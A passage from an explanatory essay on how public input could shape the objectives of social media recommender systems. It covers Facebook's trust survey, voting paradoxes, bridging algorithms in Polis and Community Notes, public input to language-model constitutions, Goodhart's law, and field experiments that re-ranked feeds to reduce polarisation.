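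Some problems remain. The figures have to come from the company's tests, so outsiders need a way to check them. Someone also chose which effects the question mentions, and it includes news stories but not, for instance, the effect on small publishers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks* reports that Stray told a conference that platforms test thousands of changes a year. They couldn't put each one to users, even in this form. Stray thinks direct participation is often too difficult for complex recommenders and prefers to survey small groups of citizens. A platform could save questions like this for changes to the standard feed that involve a serious trade-off.

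### Facebook asks whom to trust

In January 2018, a week after announcing its "meaningful social interactions" change, Facebook said it would favour news from sources that its users trusted. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Helping Ensure News on Facebook Is From Trusted Sources* (2018) that the company had surveyed a representative sample of its American users. Facebook extended the change to India and five European countries that July, and to Brazil in August.

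Facebook's survey, which Kantrowitz published in full in *This Is Facebook's News Survey*, had two questions: "Do you recognize the following websites" and "How much do you trust each of these domains?", the second with five answers from "entirely" to "not at all". Journalists mocked its simplicity. A commentary summarised by the Benton Institute objected that people often claim to trust fake sources whose names sound familiar and vaguely credible.

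David Rand, an MIT researcher, also expected the survey to fail, until he and Gordon Pennycook tried something similar. About 1,000 people rated 60 mainstream, highly partisan and fake news sites. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about many mainstream outlets, but on average both strongly distrusted the partisan and fake sites. Rand told MIT Sloan that the public's ratings had a 0.9 correlation with those of professional fact-checkers.

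Rand found a serious flaw in how Facebook planned to process the answers. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook would leave out people who didn't know a source and calculate the share of the rest who trusted it. If 90% of people know a newspaper and 55% of those trust it, while 5% know a conspiracy site and 60% of those trust it, the conspiracy site would score higher.

| | Trust among people who know the source | Trust among everyone |
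|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 55% | 49.5% |
| Conspiracy site | 60% | 3% |

Facebook's rule excludes people who are unfamiliar with a site, so the conspiracy site wins because few people except its fans know it. Rand found that partisan and fake sites did almost as well as mainstream ones when he excluded these people, and he called the idea of doing so "terrible". But counting everyone would be unfair to good publications that are new or specialised, so he suggests showing people some articles from sources they don't know before asking about those sources.

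Facebook may have reduced the problem in another way. Mosseri said that "broadly trusted" meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits, according to Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018). Fans of a conspiracy site probably read similar things, so their trust would count for less. But Facebook didn't publish the calculation, and users who answered two simple questions couldn't know which of these rules Facebook would use to turn their answers into a score.

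People might also lie if they know that their answers affect the ranking. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this by asking 984 Americans Facebook's two questions about 30 sites each. Half were told that the overall results would go to Facebook to help show more people content from trusted sites. This half was as good as the control group at distinguishing mainstream sites from the others, although their ratings were slightly more divided along party lines.

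This is encouraging for the use of surveys in ranking, but it was a single survey in which nobody had organised a campaign. Publishers would have strong reasons to organise one if a permanent survey determined their traffic. Random invitations are the main defence, because a television host can tell millions of viewers how to vote but can't get them invited. Facebook's comment threshold in 2012 had no such protection, and an activist's website helped people reach it.

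The trust survey worked better than the votes partly because it asked for a judgement that ordinary people can make. It didn't ask how much weight trust should get relative to comments or watch time. Facebook alone decided that, and Mosseri called trust a "big signal" for publishers that the company had data on.

### Interviews by language models and simulated users

Interviewers can ask respondents what they meant, which a survey doesn't allow, and may discover that someone who chose the current feed had misread the question. Interviewing people in 10,000 communities would be impractical for humans, because 10.7 million conversations of 20 minutes each would take almost 3.6 million hours, or a year's work for about 3,600 people who each spent 1,000 hours interviewing. A language model could hold the conversations at the same time and in many languages.

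Having a model interview users would help with understanding but probably not with non-response, since people who ignore a ten-second question are unlikely to accept a 20-minute interview. It could also introduce a new error. Human interviewers have different habits, so some of their influence on the answers cancels out. If a model's follow-up questions push people 5 points towards one option, they do so in every interview, so interviewing ten million people instead of a thousand would not reduce the error. The company could detect this by randomly assigning some people to human interviewers and others to different models, then comparing the results.

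Another proposal is to use models to predict how absent people would answer. Platforms already do this for surveys, though their predictions are often wrong. The food charity's models were more accurate, but each had learned from the person it represented. A model of someone who has never answered anything has to be based on the answers of people who seem similar, and if those who respond differ from those who don't, it will reproduce the survey's bias.

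An average can also hide a failure in one group. Suppose a model predicts yes-or-no answers correctly for 90% of most users but only 60% of a minority that makes up a tenth of them. Its overall accuracy is (0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 87%, but for the minority it is only a little better than tossing a coin. These may well be the people the company had most trouble reaching, and so most wanted to simulate. To check the model's accuracy for them, the company would have to recruit some of them anyway, with the same payments and persistence as for the check on its surveys. Their answers would make the simulation largely unnecessary for a question about all users, but a model that had passed such a check could somewhat improve weak estimates for thousands of small communities.

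Even accurate simulations face the political objection that the people simulated haven't taken part. The food charity's participants had approved the models that voted for them, but a user who is simulated without being asked has agreed to nothing and may not know that the model exists. They can't object to the question, ask for an option that isn't on the list or change their mind after hearing someone else. Facebook could have met its 30% threshold in 2012 by adding 317 million simulated votes, but no user would have had any more say over its rules. Simulated answers are easier to defend as a guide to whom the company should ask next. The company can send more invitations to the communities where its predictions are least certain, and pay more people there to reply.

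## Can many answers be combined into one objective?

Even if a platform had an honest, considered answer from every user, it would still have to combine those answers into one set of weights for its default feed. Letting users set their own feeds avoids this step only for those who do, and most people keep the default. The platform also has to decide whose answers to include, and that decision alone can determine the result.

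For example, a video service might ask its users whether to demote videos that people find hard to stop watching. If 70% of its 1,000 teenage users and 40% of its 9,000 adult users say yes, 4,300 out of 10,000 are in favour and the proposal fails. If the service counts only teenagers, because the change is meant to protect them, the proposal passes with 70%.

### Who counts as the community

Counting every user is the simplest choice, because the platform already has a list of them. But it leaves out non-users, and it treats someone who visits an online shop once a year the same as a seller who depends on it for a living. A city may be a better unit for local news.

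Many political theorists hold the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of this principle, under which the stakeholders in an AI system are often the general public.

The choice of objective helps determine who is affected. The map service that sends traffic through a quiet neighbourhood could keep drivers off residential streets, but people who live beside the main road would then get more noise and fumes. So nobody can finish the list of voters until they know the objective, which the voters are supposed to choose.

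One solution is to invite everyone whom any of the options would affect, in this case the residents of both areas. This works when there are few options, though whoever writes the list of options also decides who can vote. If participants can add options, the organisers have to check whether each new one affects anyone they haven't invited.

Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are in any particular case. They think some groups may deserve more weight than others, and want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide this. Someone would still have to decide how to choose the council. A lottery among the whole population seems the most defensible place to start, since nobody picks the members.

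### Majorities that contradict each other

Imagine that three groups of equal size rank three possible goals for a feed.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Connection | Accuracy | Entertainment |
| Students | Entertainment | Connection | Accuracy |
| Pensioners | Accuracy | Entertainment | Connection |

Connection beats accuracy by two to one, because parents and students prefer it. Accuracy beats entertainment by the same margin, because parents and pensioners prefer it. But entertainment also beats connection by two to one, because students and pensioners prefer it. Whichever goal the platform adopts, two-thirds of its users would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

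If the platform holds two votes in a row, it can get any of the three results by choosing which pair users vote on first. To get entertainment, it starts with connection against accuracy, then puts the winner, connection, against entertainment. To get accuracy, it starts with connection against entertainment, and to get connection, it starts with accuracy against entertainment. It can do this even if users vote freely and every vote is counted correctly.

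### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids this kind of trouble completely. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people submit. It seems reasonable to ask that such a rule meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
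- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of them. The Borda rule, which the food charity used, fails the condition about pairs. Say three of five users rank connection first, accuracy second and entertainment last, while the other two rank accuracy first, entertainment second and connection last. Accuracy wins with 7 points to connection's 6. If the company removes entertainment from the list, connection beats accuracy by 3 points to 2, although no user has changed which of the two they prefer.

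Some votes can still work despite the theorem. If the question is how much news to show, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, there can be no cycle. The median user's ideal amount, with half the other users wanting more and half wanting less, then beats or ties every alternative.

Arrow's conditions apply to rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel. A platform could ask for ratings out of ten instead, but it would have to assume that one person's eight means the same as another's, and people could exaggerate.

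The theorem isn't a reason to leave the choice to the company either, because a board of directors also has to combine its members' preferences. But it does undermine any claim that the outcome is simply "what users want", since another reasonable rule for combining the same answers might have produced a different outcome. A platform should therefore publish its rule before it collects the answers, so that it can't pick whichever rule gives the result it prefers.

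Rankings also leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that if one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the opposite, a list of preferences makes this look like a difference in taste, when each group may have arguments that the other could answer. In the invented example, pensioners might put accuracy first because they worry about scams. If the platform dealt with scams separately and pensioners then moved entertainment to the top, entertainment would beat both other goals and the cycle would disappear. A platform may therefore not need a more sophisticated voting rule if it asks people why they hold their views.

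### Testing whether a system responds to people

Bachmann and colleagues extend this approach, in which theorists judge a rule by the conditions it meets, to a whole AI system. They write the system as a function:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

For a feed, *X* could be a user opening the app, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ the stated preferences of the *n* stakeholders, and *Y* the resulting order of posts. The company isn't one of the stakeholders, because it chooses *f*.

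Equal treatment is a poor test by itself, since a system that ignores everybody treats them all equally. Bachmann and colleagues therefore add a condition called participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating their preferences. This condition can fail if a company uses the preferences for its own purposes. For example, when a user asks for help to stop watching late at night, the company learns when they find it hardest to stop and could use that to keep them watching.

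Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system breaks each condition, because no complex system will meet them all every time. An auditor could run the system with and without people's input, and count the cases in which everybody would have preferred the result without it. Another condition, fairness over time, requires that a group with 10% of the stakeholders influence at least 10% of the decisions. A platform could apply this to the cycle by giving each of the three goals a third of the feed. Bachmann and colleagues haven't yet tried these tests on a real system, but a regulator with the right access could start by comparing results with and without input, which doesn't require knowing how the system works inside.

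### Averaging people's weights

A ranking formula can combine connection, accuracy and entertainment, so a platform could ask people how much weight each should get and average their answers. A post's score under the average weights is the average of its scores under each person's weights, so if everyone's weights rank one post above another, the average weights do too.

But people also care about the feed as a whole, and it may not get steadily better for them as a weight moves towards their ideal. Suppose half of users want no news in their feed because it upsets them, and the other half want to follow the news closely. Both groups rate three versions of the feed out of ten.

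| Weight on news | People who avoid news | People who follow news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 (the average) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

A weight of 0.5 on news puts enough in the feed to upset people who avoid news, but too little to inform people who follow it. Those who follow it would rather see none and read a newspaper, so both groups prefer a feed with no news to the average of what they asked for. The platform could discover this by letting people try the averaged feed before adopting it.

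Averages also reward exaggeration. If five people want a comment weight of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2.4. If the person who wants 4 asks for 100, the average rises to 21.6, but the median is 2 in both cases. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for choosing numerical thresholds, partly because they limit this kind of strategic voting.

Medians work less well when several weights must be chosen at once. If parents put all their weight on connection, students on entertainment and pensioners on accuracy, each goal gets a weight of 1 from one group and 0 from the other two. The median weight for every goal is 0, so the combined objective gives no weight to anything. Bachmann and colleagues know of no research on choosing a set of metrics and their thresholds together, ideally with guarantees of fairness. A community designing an objective would face a very similar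 problem.

### Giving some people more votes

Participants at the food charity gave some groups more votes than others, which is sensible when a decision affects some people much more. But unequal votes don't get rid of cycles. If parents have 40% of the votes, students 25% and pensioners 35%, connection still beats accuracy with 65%, accuracy beats entertainment with 75%, and entertainment beats connection with 60%. The cycle ends only when one group has more than half the votes, and that group then gets its first choice whatever the others want.

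### Bridging: how Polis measures agreement

Bridging gives more weight to items or statements that people who usually disagree both approve of. Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan used when deciding how to regulate Uber, is a well-known example. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software sorts people who vote alike into groups. It then multiplies the groups' levels of agreement to get a score called group-aware consensus:

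score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B × …

In an invented consultation about a feed, group A has 700 members and group B has 300.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show fewer posts by politicians | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Link news clips to their original source | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple majority vote would rank the statement about politicians first, but Polis ranks the one about sources first because neither group rejects it. A simpler method is to score each statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group, which would be 20% for the statement about politicians and 65% for the one about sources. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used this method.

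*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether statements bridge groups by being vague enough for each side to read them differently. In four sets of Polis data, it found no significant link between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it bridged the groups.

The result depends heavily on how the software forms the groups. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis consultations with at least 100 participants each. The developers limit the software to reporting two to five groups, so a sixth can't appear however distinct it is. The software also builds each grouping on the one before, so outsiders can't reproduce the final groups from the votes alone. Organisers choose the first statements and decide which new ones to accept, and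 participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. Gelauff recommends that organisers reanalyse the data after voting closes.

Fixed groups may not be necessary. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a method that gives guarantees to every subset of voters, so nobody has to decide in advance which divisions matter.

### How Community Notes measures it

X uses bridging to decide which Community Notes to publish. These are short corrections that users write for misleading posts. Other users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the software finds the numbers that best explain all the ratings in this formula:

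predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software infers positions from who rates which notes alike, without being told anyone's politics, and places every rater and note on a single line with zero in the middle. The product at the end multiplies the rater's position by the note's, so it is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. This accounts for the part of a rating that comes from taking sides. The remaining approval counts towards the note's helpfulness, which must reach 0.40 for the note to qualify, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains. X also applies several other checks.

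Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (a leniency of 0), and each rater is either on the left (−1) or on the right (+1). Two notes each have ratings from 90 people on the left and 10 on the right.

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average rating, everyone | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
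| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.1 on the right, which matches the ratings. Note A has the higher average because most of its raters are on its side, but only note B passes the threshold. (The real software also pulls the estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted this model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters divided along more than one line. The main division was between left and right. They interpret a second, largely separate division as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the trust dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

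Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and a platform might reasonably want agreement across both divides. But with a single line, the software can't distinguish a note that divides people over trust from a mediocre one. It also doesn't count agreement between people with the same politics but very different levels of trust as bridging.

Bridging also needs enough raters. X publishes 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that the Greek figure would be 11.68% if Greek notes got as many ratings as others, so the shortage of raters explains the gap better than the formula does. They could make this estimate because X makes its code and data public. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have based similar systems on X's algorithm but keep their code and data private, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

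### Protecting people whom bridging leaves out

Bridging can favour what is inoffensive over what people care about most. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, imagine a platform for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts that both sides like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, so bridging fills the feed with posts about him.

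Bridging may also fail to produce a recommendation. Suppose parents, students and pensioners each approve of their top two out of three goals, and each group leaves out a different one. Every goal then has full support from two groups and none from the third, so all three goals score zero.

Revel and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, propose a protected minimum called justified representation. If a platform highlights *k* comments for *n* users, any group of at least *n* ÷ *k* users who all approve of some comment must be represented in the selection. With eight comments and 300 users, the requirement covers such groups of 38 or more. The platform first picks enough comments to meet this requirement, then fills the remaining places with the comments that score highest on its usual objective.

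They tested this on comments about campus protests from two online sessions of about 300 people each. When they picked eight comments by bridging across left, centre and right, 15% of people approved of none of them. Adding the protected minimum reduced this to 4%. For comments picked by total approvals, it reduced the share from 18% to 5%. The selections without the minimum scored only about 5% or 6% higher on their own objectives. Meeting the minimum never took more than two of the eight places.

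The guarantee is weak in theory, because a group counts as represented if just one member approves of one selected comment. It also doesn't cover groups with less than an eighth of the users. And a model predicted most of the approvals in the test, since participants had voted on only a few comments each. Even so, this is one of the easier protections for a platform to try, because little is lost by adding it. The platform would again have to decide who counts, since *n* could mean all its users or only those who saw the post.

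Bachmann and colleagues mention a safeguard for choosing an objective in which each group can veto a share of the options roughly in proportion to its size. A quarter of the users could then reject the objectives they find intolerable without being able to impose their favourite.

### Separate objectives for overlapping communities

A platform could also give each community its own objective. People who avoid news and people who follow it would then each get the feed they rated ten out of ten. But most people belong to several communities, so the platform would still have to combine objectives within one person's feed.

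Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, propose a formula for this. Each community gives a post a score, which is the community's interest in it multiplied by the larger of two numbers. One measures how well the post bridges the community's internal divisions, and the other how well it represents one side of them. The platform would pair a divisive post with posts from the other side. Leaving out a similar term for the individual, a post's score for one person is the sum over all their communities of:

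person's devotion to the community × community's weight × community's score for the post

The platform then divides the person's attention between posts in proportion to these totals.

A resident might have a devotion of 0.6 to her town and 0.4 to a running club, where both communities have a weight of 1. A post about the council scores 0.4 in the town and 0 in the club, so its total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A post about a race that will close some roads scores 0.3 in the town, where it is controversial, and 0.8 in the club, so its total is (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.50. If these were the only two posts, the race post would get about two-thirds of her attention. The platform would label that post as popular with the club and disputed in the town.

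The formula lets a council post reach people who wouldn't choose it for themselves. But communities would raise their weight by paying a subscription or accepting advertisements, so a rich club could outweigh a poor neighbourhood. Weyl and colleagues want subsidies for underserved communities to limit this. The platform would also decide who legitimately represents a community, and software would help detect which communities exist. Their design moves many decisions from the company to communities, but the company would still make the important decision about which communities to recognise. Nobody has yet built the whole system.

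### Public input to the rules for language models

Companies that make language models have gone further than social media platforms in turning public input into written rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in which Anthropic asked Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot. Using Polis, 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275, then kept those with a group-aware consensus of at least about 0.72. They chose this cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

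The two lists shared about half their concepts, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's list did about as well on language and maths as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying together the levels of agreement within the two opinion groups offers some protection against this, but it doesn't protect a minority within either group.

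Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. A feed's designers can't do the same, because choosing the weights means settling those conflicts. The experiment also didn't give the public lasting control. Anthropic now uses *Claude's Constitution* in training, and that document sets out the company's own intentions for the model.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible replies to sensitive questions. A model used the company's written rules to rank the same replies, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

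The participants also rated criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10 and could write their own. The criteria often conflicted: for a question about polygyny in Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) produced a full list of about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions, and a short version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each question. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Yet when they used each version to predict how a crowd would order new replies, they got 75% of the pairs right with the full list and 76% with the short one. A company that judged the two versions only by this measure would see no reason to keep the criteria that mattered to a minority.

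## Does a changed objective deliver what people asked for?

Suppose the residents of the invented town settle their differences and ask for a feed with "less hostility and more useful local news". That request is too broad for engineers to rank posts by. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* makes the same point about the goal of keeping users entertained, which doesn't specify which post to show to which person at a given moment. The engineers have to turn the request into a score for each post, and the scores can improve while the residents get something they didn't mean.

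### From a request to a ranking

The engineers start with a definition they can apply to one post at a time. "Hostility" could mean insults, threats, contempt for a political party or anger of any kind. Anger of any kind would include a furious complaint about a flooded street, which the residents may well want to see. "Useful" is harder to define, because it depends on the reader and on the rest of the feed. The first post about a road closure is useful and the fifth isn't, but the engineers can't distinguish them with a definition that treats each post separately.

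People then label examples. Raters from another city may mistake local teasing for abuse, so it would be better to ask residents. Residents will also disagree with each other, and if engineers keep only the majority's label for each post, the classifier won't learn what the minority meant by "hostile".

The classifier uses the labelled examples to score every other post, but it can learn to detect the wrong feature. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a large field experiment with alternative feeds, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected comment length. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive comments.

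Even a fairly good classifier makes many mistakes when detecting something rare. If 50 of the town's 1,000 daily posts are hostile, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 4% of the rest, it flags 40 hostile posts and 38 harmless ones. Almost half of the posts the feed demotes are then ones nobody complained about.

Next, someone has to choose the weights. Suppose the new score is the usual score, plus the prediction for useful local news, minus the prediction for hostility times its weight.

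| Post | Usual score | Useful local news | Hostility | New score, hostility weight 2 | New score, hostility weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council report that quotes a shouting match | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a hostility weight of 2, the cat post ranks above the council report, although the residents asked for more local news. The report ranks first only if the weight is below 1.25. The two halves of the request conflict here, and the residents didn't say which matters more.

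The company then runs a live test. It might find that hostile posts fell by 30%, but if it counts them with the same classifier that demoted them, the count will repeat the classifier's mistakes. Residents could check the result by labelling a new random sample of posts from both feeds.

Finally, an outcome survey measures whether residents' lives have changed in the way they wanted. One feed in the Challenge added posts from reliable news organisations, up to 15% of what each person saw. Its users did no better than other people at telling true headlines from false ones, so adding news to a feed doesn't guarantee that people will be better informed. But each survey included only five headlines, which may have been too few to detect what people had learned.

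### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. The town could test its hostility classifier by comparing the scores with residents' own judgements of posts that weren't among the labelled examples. It should also check that the scores don't follow something irrelevant, such as a post's length or its author's party, a check the nuance classifier would have failed. Validation takes time, and the Challenge's researchers didn't systematically validate every classifier they used. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the researchers, lists constructing outcome measures and relying on toxicity scores among the difficulties of this work.

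A measure that passes these checks can still fail once a platform optimises for it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target stops tracking what it measured. People may game the measure, for example by putting the town's name in every headline or replacing insults with sarcasm that the classifier misses. The measure can also fail without gaming, because a ranker picks the few highest-scoring posts out of thousands, and these include a disproportionate number whose scores are too high by mistake. A nuance score slightly biased towards long comments could be right on average and still fill the top of the page with rambling ones.

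Replies on X are a likely example of Goodhart's law. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users in autumn 2024, using the same list of 19 values as the slider experiment. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to express their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's ranking amplified correlated negatively with theirs, at −0.15.

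People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well. Their replies fitted much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. But X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, a ratio it had reduced to ten to one by 2026. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting creates a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the system then shows them more such posts, and they reply to those as well. Replies could therefore be a reasonable sign of interest that becomes much less reliable when a feed rewards them. The researchers didn't test the loop directly, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. But the explanation fits what happened after Facebook's 2018 change, when rewarding comments also rewarded arguments.

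The town can limit the damage by labelling new posts every few months and keeping some measures out of the ranking. If the hostility score keeps falling while residents report as many fights as before, the score no longer measures hostility accurately.

### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement is a poor proxy, a platform could rank posts by users' opinions of them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, simulated this on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

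The researchers report differences in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations moves an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
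| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

So engagement ranking showed people angrier political tweets than they wanted. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed.

But hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A resident who asks for less hostility may also mean less hostility towards people like them, and a ranking based on individual ratings would give them that. Many tweets had tied ratings, and when Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

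The users supplied the ratings in this study, but the researchers chose the question and the rule for turning answers into a feed. No community discussed what the feed was for. Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show how people would have reacted to it over time. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by engagement. With all of Twitter's posts, they might have found polite tweets from the other side that people were happy to read.

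### Demoting hostile posts on X

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's real X feeds. *Science* published the work in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, sent the posts to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order, so X didn't have to cooperate. The drawback, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, is that researchers have little access to posts the platform considered but didn't send.

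The researchers chose the objective, basing it on eight attitudes from earlier research on threats to democracy, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A language model checked each political post for all eight, and the system treated posts that expressed at least four as harmful. A post that called for violence but expressed only two of the other attitudes would have stayed where it was.

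In summer 2024, 1,256 people completed one of two ten-day experiments. Everyone used their feed as normal for three days, then the treatment groups saw re-ranked feeds for seven days. One experiment moved harmful posts down the feed and the other added more of them. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer harmful posts | More harmful posts |
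|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to these posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Change in anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The effects ran in opposite directions, which makes it more believable that the posts caused the change. But both confidence intervals come close to zero, removing nine-tenths of the harmful posts warmed people's feelings by only about two degrees, and the effect on anger had faded by the final survey. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders, describes a similar pattern, in which redesigns change what people see more than they reduce polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, so a platform might be able to make this change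 without losing much engagement, though a larger study could still find a small loss.

### Five feeds over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was bigger and longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, its browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or receive one of five alternatives.

| Feed | What it did | Who chose it | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
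|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | The research team | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | The research team | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Expert judges | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a model predicted both parties would value | Expert judges | Not significant |
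| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources | Expert judges | −0.044 |

Judges picked the three feeds from designs that other researchers had entered in a competition with $60,000 in prizes. Users and communities had no part in the choice.

Across all five new feeds, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 49th among people with normal feeds. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which someone who asks for less hostility may not want.

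The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance, so there was a fair chance that at least one would be statistically significant by luck. The effect on polarisation was only narrowly significant, but it is probably real, because all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction and the effect was similar in size to the one in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

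People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X is good evidence that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise the time people spend there, so a different objective doesn't have to reduce that time.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's newsletter, offers two explanations: the designers never had a proper cycle of testing with users, and news about the other side may be depressing. The first explanation supports participatory design, because people who tried early versions could have said what was wrong with them. The second is a harder problem, because residents might ask for a feed that improves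 relations in the town, dislike using it, and then have to decide which of their opinions should count.

Some redesigned feeds are more enjoyable. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of the extreme accounts that engagement ranking favours. People with the third feed, whose objective was again designed by researchers, saw less toxic content and enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

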